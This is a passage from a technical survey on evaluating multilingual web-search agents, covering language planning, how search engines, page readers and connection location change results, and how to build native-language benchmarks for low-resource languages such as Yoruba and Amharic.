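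Much of that row probably comes from the labels. In the printed examples, the designated language is part of the cover, and searching in the prompt language doesn't count as progress towards the other needed languages. One question about a church in Krasyliv needs Dutch and Polish. With English and Chinese prompts, Claude Opus 4.8 searched in Polish but never in Dutch, and the audit labelled the cover incomplete. With a Polish prompt, it again never searched in Dutch, but the audit labelled the run "wrong route". Its behaviour also changed in that run, where it made many Ukrainian and Russian queries. Still, when a two-language cover includes the prompt language, an agent that searches in that language and misses the other can't receive the "incomplete" label.

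This affects the first row less, although a Polish prompt does make a Polish query more likely. The first row is also the most useful for judging whether covering all the needed languages matters. Compared with English prompts, about 15 more runs per hundred covered them all, but less than one more per hundred gave the right answer. Even at the top of the interval, the gain is only 3.3 right answers per hundred runs.

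Asking in the designated language could also cause problems that hide a benefit. Models may understand a Lithuanian question less well than an English one, and some of the translations are faulty. Reviewers checked a tenth of the designated-language questions, passed 90% of those and corrected the rest. If the unchecked questions have a similar error rate, around 18 of them still contain an error. A developer shouldn't expect to improve accuracy just by translating the prompt into a language connected with the question.

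### How successful runs differed

In the median run that gave a correct answer, 25.0% of the queries were in the needed languages, compared with 13.7% in the median run that gave a wrong one. Among runs with at least one query in a needed language, the first such query typically came at the fourth search action in correct runs and at the sixth in incorrect runs. After that query, 18.6% of the queries in correct runs were back in the prompt language, compared with 36.2% in incorrect runs. Returns to English were also slightly less frequent in correct runs.

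These figures don't show that switching languages early causes right answers, so they don't justify a rule such as "reach a local language by the fourth search". An easy question may point to its language straight away, leading to both an early switch and a right answer. The share of queries in the cover's languages also falls when an agent gets stuck and starts trying everything. Even in the median right run, three quarters of the queries were in languages outside the cover, so a tester shouldn't treat such queries as wasted.

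Giving an agent more languages to search can make it perform worse. In MARS, Qi and colleagues gave agents first a Wikipedia collection in the user's language, then the English one as well, and finally the collections in all languages. An agent without search training did worse as languages were added, while their trained agent remained stable. The questions ask for single facts and don't require several languages, so the extra collections mostly distracted the untrained agent.

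Part of the training taught the agent not to repeat itself. If a run contains $n$ search commands and $n_d$ remain after merging near-duplicates, the extra reward is

$$R_{\text{red}} = \begin{cases} \lambda\, n_d/n & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. Unlike DeepDive's penalty for similar queries, this gives an agent nothing for varied searches that end in a wrong answer. With the reward, the share of repeated searches was 4.9% instead of 22.3%, and the agent used 2.6 commands per question instead of 5.5. Exact-match accuracy rose by less than one point, from 39.8% to 40.6%, so the main benefit was a saving in searches.

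### Planning and tracking the languages

Nobody has tested whether a language plan improves an agent's accuracy on questions like these, so the following procedure is cautious. It helps the agent notice a language it has overlooked but doesn't require the agent to work through a fixed list.

1. **Split the question into clues.** For each clue, note the place, the period and the kind of person or institution, and use them to guess one or two languages. A guess can be wrong, so the agent should treat it as provisional.
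2. **Begin with the most distinctive clue.** Search for it in the likeliest local language within the first few queries, and in English if the subject is international.
3. **Keep a log for each clue.** It should list the languages searched, the number of different queries in each, and the names found. A program should fill in the languages and queries, because the agent may lose track of them. In CocoonBench, the software compresses old search results when the context reaches 65,536 tokens, and details could easily disappear at that point.
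4. **Carry names from one language to the next.** Record any alternative spelling beside the one on the page.
5. **Change language when progress stops.** Two or three differently worded queries without a new name or fact are a reasonable limit to start with.
6. **Check the candidate against every clue.** Stop when pages in any language confirm them all, even if the agent hasn't used every language in its plan. If a clue remains unconfirmed, the answer should mention it.

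Partway through the labour camp question, the log might look like this:

| Clue | Queries so far | Names found | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial official who died in the camp | 3 Russian | Matvey Spiridonov, Vyatlag | Confirm his earlier post |
| Veterinarian and municipal head who died in the same camp | 2 English, 2 Russian | None | Try Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian with the camp's name |
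| Later administrative centre of the camp | None | None | Search in Russian for the history of Vyatlag |

The agent can now look for the administrative centre without knowing who the veterinarian was. If it finds Lesnoy, a Latvian page about Ermansons would confirm that it has the right camp. If it finished searching in each language before starting the next, it might make fifty queries about the veterinarian before the one that finds the answer.

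A developer can test the procedure by running the same agent on the same questions with three prompts: its usual one, one that adds the log and the steps above, and one that names the languages in the cover. The third prompt isn't available in real use, but it gives a rough idea of how much perfect language planning could help. If it doesn't raise accuracy, a better plan probably won't either, and the developer should work on how the agent words queries or checks clues.

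The main measure should be how often the agent answers correctly. The number of languages covered helps show whether the agent followed the plan, but testers should always compare that number between right and wrong runs before blaming a failure on a missing language.

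## Choosing the search engine, the page reader and the search location

An agent can choose the right language, word its query well, and still fail because its tools don't reach the page. On a Korean task, for example, the final score doesn't distinguish this failure from poor Korean.

### Engines and their settings

Two engines can return very different pages for the same query. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared Google's and Bing's ordinary results for 100 queries and found an average rank-biased overlap of 0.14. This measure runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists, and gives most weight to the top results. Agents usually see only the first five or ten results, so switching engines gives them largely different pages.

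Published scores on Chinese tests come from agents using different search engines. *TreeSeeker* (2026), whose tests include BrowseComp-ZH, used Bing to search and Firecrawl to read pages. *InfoAgent* (2025) used Google, with Brave and Bing as substitutes when Google returned nothing. Its searches were set to the United States and English by default, and its developers changed these settings to China and Chinese for the Chinese tests. Anyone who reuses such an agent without changing the defaults will be testing Chinese questions on search results for English speakers in the United States.

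Browsing history can also change the results. In *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of searches about the Israel–Palestine conflict, bots that had first visited twenty websites got more varied results than bots with no history. The difference was significant only for Google. A tester who searches through a browser should start every run with a clean browser profile.

### The same agent with different engines

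*InfoDeepSeek* (2025) varied only the agent's search engine. The agent could take up to five search steps per question. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Search engine | Gemini-2.5-Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| DuckDuckGo | 14.3 | 9.0 |
| Bing | 33.9 | 19.2 |
| Yahoo | 33.5 | 25.7 |
| Google | 34.3 | 28.6 |

Gemini's accuracy more than doubled and DeepSeek's tripled when they used Google instead of DuckDuckGo. *InfoDeepSeek* attributes this to Google's broader coverage, but Gemini did almost as well with Bing, which has long supplied most of DuckDuckGo's ordinary web results. So the cause is more likely to be how the agent got DuckDuckGo's results, or the text that came with them, than gaps in DuckDuckGo's coverage.

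*InfoDeepSeek* also comes close to directly testing whether it helps to tell an agent which language to search in. Agents mostly searched in the language of the prompt, and English prompts beat Chinese ones on most measures. Agents did best when told to search in the predominant language for the subject. This supports searching for local facts in the local language, although the models tested date from early 2025.

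The text that a search engine returns with each result can matter as much as the ranking. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025), one agent scored 57.0% on GAIA with Brave, 58.2% with Exa and 64.2% with Tavily. The paper attributes Tavily's lead mainly to its summaries, which a language model writes, whereas Brave copies extracts from the page. The lead over Brave is only 12 questions out of 165. Tavily's lead could disappear or reverse in a language that the summarising model handles badly.

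An agent can also score similarly with search engines that return different amounts of evidence. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, tested a GPT-5.4 agent on 100 hard English questions with each of three search services, keeping the page reader the same. It answered 25 correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. But Brave's results contained enough evidence to answer 30 of the questions before the agent opened a page, compared with 16 for each of the others.

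With one attempt per service, the agent answered 44 questions correctly with at least one of the three services. Combining them wouldn't necessarily give 44%, because three attempts with Brave alone would also have solved more than 25 questions at least once.

None of these comparisons includes Baidu, Naver or Yandex, the engines that matter most for Chinese, Korean and Russian. K-BrowseComp's main results also come from a single service, Perplexity.

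### What outside engines reach in China and Korea

*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares the sources that Baidu and Google cite in their AI overviews, the generated summaries on a results page. The researchers translated 500 English queries from Bing users into Chinese and submitted both versions to both engines in June and July 2026. Baidu produced an overview for 82% of the Chinese queries but only 4% of the English ones, so an agent may get much less from Baidu if it searches in English.

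For the Chinese queries, Baidu cited 443 different sites and Google cited 2,843. They had 103 in common, or 3.2% of the combined list. This percentage understates the overlap, because the lists differ so much in length that they could have shared at most 16%. Even so, fewer than a quarter of Baidu's sites also appeared in Google's Chinese overviews.

Baidu's most frequent sources were mainly its own services, such as Baidu Baike and the question-and-answer site Baidu Zhidao. Li, Guan and colleagues report that one site provided 27.1% of Baidu's references, but their counting rule allows each site only one reference per overview. With 410 overviews and 6,154 references, the maximum would be 6.7%. The 27.1% figure probably includes repeated references, so it is a poor guide to how dominant the site is.

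The two engines' answers were still similar in meaning, with a median similarity of 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. For translated general-knowledge queries, different sources often lead to much the same answer. Questions about a Chinese company or a local official would be a harder test. The researchers also searched from Milan, where Baidu may behave differently than in China. A site that an overview doesn't cite may still be in the engine's index.

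Location also affects whether a page opens. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) describes an older comparison by Jiang of 3,160 search results, in which 400 of Google's links were inaccessible in China, compared with 171 of Baidu's. An agent that searches with Google but opens pages from a server in Shanghai would lose many of its results. An agent that opens pages from abroad may fail on Chinese sites that refuse foreign connections.

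Search agents may also miss information on closed platforms. Chinese organisations publish many announcements as articles inside WeChat, a messaging app with its own search function, and outside search engines don't reliably index them. Naver, the largest Korean search company, hosts blogs and discussion forums called cafés, where many posts are visible only to members. K-BrowseComp excludes pages that need a login, so its scores don't measure how much such platforms reduce an agent's performance.

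To find out whether the search engine or the page reader is the bottleneck, a tester can search for the exact titles of 50 public pages from each platform, then give the pages' addresses to the reader. The test takes an afternoon. If the search finds only 10 of the 50 WeChat articles but the reader opens 45, the problem is the engine's coverage. A different engine won't help much if the search finds 45 and the reader opens only 10.

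Local formats commonly cause page readers to fail. A Naver blog post sits in a frame inside the page, so a simple reader may fetch only the outer page and return almost nothing. Korean public offices publish many documents as HWP files, a Korean word processor format that many readers can't open. Limits that developers set with English pages in mind can also cause failures. The reader that Selvam and Ghosh used timed out after 15 seconds, and a slow or distant server could easily take longer.

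The page reader may also discard the right passage. *InfoAgent* writes the text beside each search result by cutting the page into pieces of 128 tokens and using BM25 to choose 40 of them. BM25 ranks pieces by the words they share with the query, so it has little basis for choosing from a long Korean page when the query is in English.

### HyperBrowseComp

*HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) compared search tools in more languages than any of these studies. Native or highly proficient speakers wrote its 423 questions in 13 languages, rather than translating them from English, and a second person checked each question and its evidence. The team began with 500 questions and removed 77 that models could answer without the internet. They removed a question if at least two of seven models answered it correctly, or if one did and the answer was too specific to be a likely guess.

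Many of the questions require more than reading. One German question describes a video in which a YouTuber says that the developers of a truck-driving game placed a speed-limit sign correctly but got the pavement wrong. The agent has to find the video, identify the real street, notice a bank nearby, and look up a figure in that bank's 2010 pay report.

Five models used their providers' own search, with no separate tool for opening pages. Three of them also ran with Exa, which could search and read pages. Models had up to 25 research steps in both settings. One model also ran in OWL, a framework in which several copies of a model divide the work and can inspect pages, images, video and audio. OWL searched with DuckDuckGo and Wikipedia.

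Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, at 31.68%, with its built-in search. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, which ran only with built-in search, scored 15.8% and 11.6%. The table lists the other results in percent. Each arrow points from the score with built-in search to the score with Exa.

| Language (questions) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash in OWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
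| Arabic (32) | 53 → 31 | 47 → 22 | 31 → 38 | 22 |
| Chinese (34) | 41 → 41 | 29 → 32 | 24 → 29 | 24 |
| Filipino (36) | 47 → 31 | 39 → 25 | 25 → 36 | 36 |
| German (38) | 13 → 16 | 8 → 16 | 11 → 21 | 5 |
| Indonesian (39) | 23 → 10 | 10 → 8 | 18 → 15 | 13 |
| Javanese (35) | 23 → 23 | 20 → 14 | 14 → 20 | 26 |
| Korean (35) | 26 → 14 | 20 → 11 | 3 → 14 | 9 |
| Russian (22) | 23 → 9 | 18 → 14 | 9 → 9 | 14 |
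| Spanish (35) | 20 → 23 | 20 → 20 | 29 → 34 | 20 |
| Telugu (34) | 35 → 12 | 26 → 15 | 24 → 32 | 6 |
| Thai (39) | 21 → 3 | 23 → 5 | 13 → 13 | 13 |
| Uzbek (19) | 42 → 26 | 26 → 26 | 26 → 37 | 11 |
| Vietnamese (25) | 60 → 64 | 56 → 40 | 28 → 60 | 36 |
| **All (423)** | **31.7 → 22.2** | **25.5 → 18.2** | **19.1 → 26.7** | **17.7** |

Switching from built-in search to Exa reversed the ranking of Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini was 12.5 points ahead with built-in search but 4.5 points behind with Exa. For all three models, the overall change between the two tools is too large to be sampling error.

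The Korean results show how easily a tester could mistake a difference in search tools for a difference in language ability. With built-in search, Gemini 3.7 Flash answered nine of the 35 Korean questions and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one. With Exa, each answered five. The numbers are small, but the equal scores with Exa give no reason to think that Gemini is better at Korean.

Aji and colleagues suggest that Gemini is closely adapted to Google's services, such as Google Search and YouTube. That would explain its losses with Exa. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain is harder to interpret, because the Exa setting changed the search index and also added a page reader.

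OWL's low score is partly due to crashes, since 93 of its 423 runs ended without a usable result and were counted as wrong. Even in the completed runs, Gemini was right only 22.7% of the time. Aji and colleagues also describe Gemini's built-in search as cheaper because it used 14 million tokens, compared with 664 million with Exa. However, the built-in search took 130 hours instead of 23, so its token count probably leaves out much of the work on Google's side.

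#### Language or video?

The test has no English questions, so it can't show a gap between English and other languages. The scores also don't rise with the amount of text each language has on the web. With built-in search, all three models in the table did better in Vietnamese and Uzbek than in German. This is unlikely to reflect their language skills, and the German questions are probably harder.

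One possible reason is the type of evidence. About 64% of all questions need something other than ordinary text, such as video, images or scanned documents. The next table groups the results by evidence type. A question can be in several groups, except those in the first row, which have no labels for other formats or arithmetic.

| Evidence (questions) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash in OWL |
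|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages only (41) | 44 → 39 | 39 → 34 | 29 → 39 | 32 |
| Video (165) | 32 → 24 | 25 → 16 | 19 → 28 | 24 |
| PDFs, books and scans (126) | 29 → 16 | 20 → 11 | 14 → 17 | 8 |
| Images (78) | 17 → 8 | 15 → 8 | 10 → 14 | 10 |
| Audio (45) | 38 → 13 | 33 → 11 | 22 → 18 | 27 |

All the models did better on the web-only questions than on the test as a whole, but the best score on them was still only 44%, so video and images aren't the only difficulty. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored about 24 points lower on audio questions with Exa than with Google's tools. This may be because Google's tools give it access to recordings that Exa's text doesn't include.

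Aji and colleagues don't break down evidence type within each language, and 41 web-only questions would leave only about three per language. The results therefore can't show whether an agent failed because its German is weak or because it can't watch a German video. A new test could separate these causes fairly easily by giving the agent a transcript or written description, in the original language, of whatever it can't see or hear. If it then answers correctly, its reading of German isn't the problem.

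Native speakers also found the questions hard. In a sample of 30 questions in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, people who could search but not use language models answered 15 correctly in an average of 90 minutes. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 13 of the 30 correctly, only eight of which the people had also answered correctly.

### The language of the question and the place it comes from

A search request also has a location, which a website can infer from the request's IP address. In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, Dmitrij Żatuchin varied this location and the query language separately. On 29 and 30 August 2026, he collected 234 answers from ChatGPT's web interface, without logging in, and from OpenAI's programming interface (API). He used connections in Germany, Norway, Türkiye and Estonia, and asked each question six times per condition.

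The main question asked for accounting software for freelancers. The table shows how many of the six answers included the local supplier that came up most often, and how many included the global product that came up most often.

| Connection | Query language | Local supplier | Global product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | German | 6 | 0 |
| Berlin | English | 3 | 6 |
| Oslo | Norwegian | 6 | 0 |
| Oslo | English | 1 | 6 |
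| Istanbul | Turkish | 6 | 0 |
| Istanbul | English | 0 | 6 |
| Tallinn | Estonian | 6 | 1 |
| Tallinn | English | 0 | 6 |

When Żatuchin asked in Turkish from Berlin, the answers were in Turkish but mostly recommended German suppliers. Lexware, a German product, appeared in five of the six answers, while no Turkish supplier appeared in more than one. Of the six answers to questions asked in Russian from Tallinn, four named an Estonian supplier and none named a Russian one. In this category, the connection's location determined which country's suppliers appeared, and the query language affected whether local suppliers appeared at all.

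The pattern disappeared when Żatuchin asked about project management software. No local supplier appeared in any language, although Germany, for example, has several. He suggests that accounting differs because national tax rules govern it, but he tested only these two categories.

The large differences in the accounting answers come from one question. The difference in the top recommendation between English and the local language had a p-value of 0.015 in Norway and 0.061 in Germany. These p-values account only for chance variation between repeats of that question, so they don't show whether other questions would produce a similar difference. The limits Żatuchin lists include the lack of citations in the web answers, the small number of runs, the undisclosed model behind the web interface and the lack of control for time of day. The company he heads, which sells measurements of how brands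 appear in AI answers, paid for the study.

An agent may run on a server far from its user, so its searches may not reflect where the user is. In Żatuchin's tests, the API had no user location, and English questions got American answers. A Busan resident who asks an agent without the user's location about mattress collection may get answers meant for Americans, whatever language the agent searches in. The developer should pass the user's city to the agent and set the search tool's country, then check that the results change.

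The study also shows that automatic counts of names can include false matches. Three Turkish suppliers have names that are ordinary words, including Kolay, which means "easy". A count that ignored capitalization found Kolay in four of the six Turkish answers from Berlin, but every match was the adjective.

### A tool-swap test

To find out whether a poor Korean score comes from the search engine or the agent, a tester can run the same agent with two engines and check each step between the query and the answer. The test needs perhaps 200 Korean questions, each with a known page that contains its answer.

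1. **Check the pages.** Open each one in an ordinary browser in Korea and remove the questions whose page has disappeared. Record how the question writer found the page, because questions written with Naver's help will favour Naver.
2. **Test the indexes.** Search for each page's exact title in both engines, with Korean language and country settings. Repeat a sample with the default settings and from a server in Korea to see whether either makes a difference.
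3. **Test the page reader.** Give it all 200 addresses and check that it returns the passage with the answer.
4. **Get a human comparison.** Have a Korean speaker who doesn't know the answers write three queries for each question.
5. **Run the agent with both engines.** Change nothing but the engine, alternate between the two, and run each question several times.
6. **Log each stage.** Record whether the results included the known page, whether the reader returned the right passage, and whether the answer was correct. Count correct answers that didn't use the known page separately, since the agent may have used another page or its memory.

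The table shows two invented outcomes for one run of 200 questions. For simplicity, every correct answer comes from the known page.

| Number of questions where… | Case 1: outside engine | Case 1: Korean engine | Case 2: outside engine | Case 2: Korean engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the exact title finds the page | 110 | 170 | 172 | 176 |
| the Korean speaker's queries find it | 88 | 136 | 140 | 144 |
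| the agent's queries find it | 77 | 119 | 68 | 70 |
| the reader returns the right passage | 66 | 102 | 58 | 60 |
| the agent answers correctly | 56 | 87 | 49 | 51 |

In case 1, the outside engine has a weak index. With either engine, the agent finds 70% of the pages that the engine can return when searched by title, but the Korean engine can return many more of these pages. Accuracy rises from 28% to 43.5% with the Korean engine. If the agent answers 12 questions correctly only with the outside engine and 43 only with the Korean one, the 15.5-point gain has a margin of error of about ±7 points and is unlikely to be due to chance.

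In case 2, the agent is weak. Both engines have nearly all the pages, and the Korean speaker finds about 80% of those, but the agent finds only 40%. Changing the engine adds two correct answers. The developer should work on the agent's queries, for example by telling it to reuse official terms from its first results, or try another model.

If searching for exact titles finds the pages but the Korean speaker's queries fail as often as the agent's, the engine may rank the pages badly, or the questions may contain too little information to search with. If the right page appears in the results much more often than the agent gets the passage, the page reader may be failing, or the agent may not be opening the right result. Step 3 distinguishes these last two causes because it tests the reader without the agent.

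## Testing agents in languages with little text on the web

The tool-swap test requires a page known to contain the answer to each question. Someone writing questions in Korean can find 200 such pages fairly quickly, but someone writing in Yoruba or Amharic may find that no page in that language has the answer, in which case changing the search engine won't help.

### Tests by language

Two tests that cover less-resourced languages use simulated websites. *X-WebAgentBench* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses an online shop translated into 14 languages. *LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) uses six websites in English, Amharic, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu. The table lists both tests with the main ones from earlier sections.

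| Test | Languages | Questions or tasks | Web | Number per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | English | Native | Live | 1,266 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | Chinese | Native | Live | 289 |
| K-BrowseComp | Korean | Native | Live | 300, plus 100 synthetic |
| HyperBrowseComp | 13, including Arabic, Indonesian, Javanese, Telugu, Uzbek and Vietnamese | Native | Live | 19–39 |
| MARCA | English, Portuguese | Same questions in both | Live | 52 |
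| GAIA in MAPS | 11 besides English, including Arabic and Hindi | Machine-translated | Live | 165 |
| GAIA-v2-LILT | Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean, Portuguese | Translated and adapted | Live | 165 |
| CocoonBench | English, Chinese and 33 others | Generated from Wikidata, then translated | Live | 200 in English and Chinese, about 6 in each of the others |
| XBCP | Evidence in 12, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu | English, with translated documents | Fixed corpus | 69–70 |
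| X-WebAgentBench | 14, including Arabic, Hindi, Swahili, Urdu and Vietnamese | Translated | Simulated shop | 200 |
| LoWAgent | English, Amharic, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu | Translated | Six simulated sites | 600 |

These languages have little test coverage. Arabic, Indonesian, Telugu and Vietnamese each have only 25 to 39 natively written questions for the live web. Hindi, with about 600 million speakers, appears only in translated tests. Swahili and Yoruba appear only in translated documents or a translated shop. None of these tests has natively written questions in an African language for the live web. New tests come out almost every month, so it's worth searching again before building one.

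Tests of related skills are easier to find. *Benchmarking Hindi LLMs* (Kamath, Singla and colleagues, 2025) includes Hindi tests of function calling and of chat based on retrieved documents. *SEATauBench* (2026) covers customer service tasks in Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Chinese. Neither requires an agent to find a page on the web.

Developers who build models for a particular language may still test search in English. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an Arabic-centred model, but its deep-search tests are BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, which are both in English. A good score on them is weak evidence that the model can find, for example, an Arabic court notice.

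### What the simulated websites test

X-WebAgentBench adapts *WebShop* (2022), a simulated online shop in English. The agent gets an instruction, such as to buy a large yellow coat below a certain price. It searches the shop, reads the results, and clicks through to a purchase. GPT-4o averaged 1.8 searches and 3.8 clicks per task.

Wang and colleagues translated the instructions with Google Translate and the products with GPT-4, because each tool did better on that kind of text in a trial. GPT-4 then compared the translations with the English originals, and people checked the translations it rated highly. Each instruction comes with about 211 products on average, so the agent chooses from a small catalogue.

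In the shopping test, GPT-4o scored 42.1 out of 100 in Swahili, 41.7 in Chinese, 34.6 in German and 18.5 in Thai. Swahili scored higher than German because the test removes Swahili's main disadvantage, the shortage of Swahili text on the web. The Swahili shop has the same kinds of products and descriptions as the German one, and the agent doesn't have to find the shop. The test therefore shows whether an agent can follow a Swahili instruction and use a Swahili page, but not whether it can find such a page on the web.

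Wang and colleagues also had no English control. They report a gap with English of over 20%, but their English score comes from another study that used the original WebShop. The gap therefore includes differences between the two shops.

Translating the shop back into English with Google Translate lowered GPT-4o's average from 37.1 to 29.0. More than half of that drop came from Arabic and Urdu, where scores fell from 41.3 and 34.2 to about 2. Without those two languages, the average fell only from 37.0 to 33.5. Llama3-8B's Arabic score rose with translation, so GPT-4o's very low scores in the two languages may have been due to a fault in its runs. Translation raised Llama3-8B's average by 3.8 points and Qwen2-7B's by 3.7. These are all old models, but translation may still be worth trying with a small model that reads the language poorly.

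LoWAgent is a better test of the language gap because all five versions of each site share the same code and records. Its sites include a railway ticket office, a government portal and a discussion forum. Monjur and colleagues used a language model to help with translation, and native speakers reviewed the translations. The table gives accuracy on the 450 text tasks as a percentage for English and as the difference from English in percentage points for the other languages.

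| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4 | −1.5 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3 | −6.6 | −7.3 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6 | −8.9 | −11.2 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2 | −10.4 | −14.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 52.9 | −12.2 | −9.8 | −11.1 | −18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | −11.6 | −16.0 | −12.7 | −34.5 |

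Amharic is the hardest language for most of these models, and Llama-3.1-8B solved only 6.4% of the Amharic tasks. All the models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so some of the loss might disappear with more reasoning.

Monjur and colleagues also added a cookie notice and a pop-up advertisement, which the agent had to dismiss. Gemini's success rate fell from around 80% to below 20% across the languages, a far larger drop than any change of language caused. A tester should therefore rule out such obstacles before attributing an agent's failures to its Amharic.

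Training on a fifth of the text tasks raised the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B by around 5 points, with larger gains in the other four languages than in English. But the training tasks were in all five languages, so the gains aren't evidence of transfer from English. An easy way to measure transfer would be to train on the English tasks alone and test in Amharic.

### How little text there is

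mC4, a collection of web text from 2021, gives a rough idea of the imbalance. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) lists its token counts for several African languages. English has about 2.7 trillion.

| Language | Tokens in mC4 | English tokens for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1 billion | 2,700 |
| Hausa | 200 million | 14,000 |
| Igbo | 90 million | 30,000 |
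| Xhosa | 60 million | 46,000 |

The web has grown since 2021, so these figures are only a rough guide to the current imbalance. The same list gives zero tokens for Luganda and Nigerian Pidgin because mC4 has no category for either language, even though people write both online.

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia, too, has between ten and a thousand times fewer articles in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Pidgin than in high-resource languages with as many speakers. Pidgin has about 1,600 articles, while English has more than seven million.

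The number of Wikipedia articles in a language can be misleadingly high or low. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has about six million, but a bot wrote nearly all of them. Pidgin has very few, yet models do almost as well in it as in English, probably because the two languages share so much vocabulary.

The term "low-resource" covers very different languages. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), models did best in Swahili and worst in languages such as Wolof on reading, reasoning and translation tasks in 14 African languages. Testers therefore can't assume that an agent's results in Swahili will hold in Wolof.

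### What translated documents leave out

XBCP showed that agents could often answer from Yoruba pages once they had them, but those pages were translations of English ones, which guaranteed that every fact had a page in the language. On the real web, a fact may have no page in the language for at least three reasons.

In a language with little text on the web, the page an agent needs may not exist. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *AfrIFact* when they built a fact-checking test in ten African languages. They could collect native Wikipedia and news articles about local culture and events, but they lacked structured health documents in these languages, so they had people translate English pages from the World Health Organization. The resulting test is useful for measuring retrieval, but a Twi speaker who searches the web won't necessarily find the translated pages.

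The fact may also exist only in speech or on paper. A Hausa radio station may announce a market closure without publishing any text, and a library may scan an old Yoruba newspaper without making the text searchable. If a tester transcribes and translates such sources for a corpus, the agent no longer has to find the recording or read the scan.

The page that answers a question may be in a different language from the question. Nigeria's statistical office publishes in English, and Senegal's government mostly publishes in French. A fact about a Javanese village is more likely to be on a page in Indonesian than in Javanese. If a tester translates a Senegalese decree from French into Wolof, an agent can find it by searching in Wolof. That search would fail on the real web, where the agent needs to recognise that the decree is in French.

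### Three needs behind a question

Suppose a Yoruba speaker in Ibadan asks an agent three questions in Yoruba.

One question is about what a local chief said on a Yoruba radio programme. The agent has to search in Yoruba for this local fact, and may have to listen to a recording. Search habits learned from English training questions are probably least useful here.

Another question is what Nigeria's total fertility rate was in 2023. The answer is a local fact, but it is recorded in an English survey report, so the agent needs to understand the question in Yoruba, search in English and answer in Yoruba.

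The last question is which country has won the most football World Cups. This is a world fact that the agent can find in almost any large language. If it fails, the most likely causes are the wording of the question or the answer, rather than a missing page.

Developers can't tell what to improve from a test that combines these needs into one score, because each need requires a different fix. Better speech recognition might help with the radio programme but won't help with the survey report.

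NaijaFacts separates some of these effects, though it tests models without search. Native speakers wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health statistics, in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Pidgin, then translated them into English. Afolabi and colleagues asked the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The table shows average accuracy for eight models, in percent.

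| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Yoruba | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than language. This is true in points, since the models lose 30 points when the English question is about Nigeria but only 9 when the Nigerian question is in Yoruba. But the models scored only 20 points on Nigeria in English, and switching to Yoruba reduced their accuracy by a similar proportion for all three countries, 44% for Nigeria, 44% for the UK and 47% for the US.

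Letting the models answer Yoruba questions in English raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. The paper concludes that a model that fails in Yoruba lacks the fact. That conclusion is too strong, because the questions were still in Yoruba, and a model that misread one would fail whichever language it answered in. Some models also answered more questions correctly when asked in English.

A search agent could look up the missing statistics, so the 30-point gap might shrink a lot. Nobody has published that comparison, but running the same questions with a search tool would be simple. The test would cover local facts recorded in other languages and foreign facts asked for in Yoruba, but not facts recorded only in Yoruba.

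### Writing a native test

If question writers work backwards from a known answer, as BrowseComp's did, every answer is on some web page, so the test doesn't measure how agents handle facts that aren't on the web. It's better to start by asking speakers of the language to write down things they want to know, before they search for anything.

Two people can then spend half an hour each looking for a public source. Suppose they do this for 400 Yoruba questions and find:

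| Best source found | Questions |
|---|---|
| A Yoruba page | 80 |
| Only a page in English or another language | 190 |
| Only a recording, image or scan | 40 |
| Nothing | 90 |

These numbers are invented, but a real count would show how often an agent needs to search in languages other than Yoruba, and how often even a perfect agent would fail. The 310 questions with sources can go into the main test. A sample of the questions without sources can test whether the agent reports that it found nothing, much as LoWAgent includes impossible tasks. These questions need a separate score, because the two people may have missed a page.

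At this stage, the people who write the questions matter more than the software. Azime and colleagues recruited native speakers through an African AI community, giving priority to linguists, and had a native-speaking coordinator for each language. Aji and colleagues gave each writer a presentation and a trial batch, then chose checkers from the writers who consistently did well. They also offered co-authorship to those who contributed substantially, which seems fair given how long it takes to write good questions.

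The question writers should come from more than one place and age group. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) notes that Swahili varies by dialect and that speakers use urban slang and mix languages. Writers should phrase questions as they would type them, even if the wording is nonstandard. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a translation exercise for agent tests in which Singapore's AI Safety Institute kept some English words in Latin letters within Hindi text because Hindi speakers often do the same.

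### Checking the answers

For each question, the writer should record the answer, its accepted spellings, the page's address, the exact passage or timestamp, the date, and one route to the answer. The writer also needs to save a copy of the page, since small local sites often disappear.

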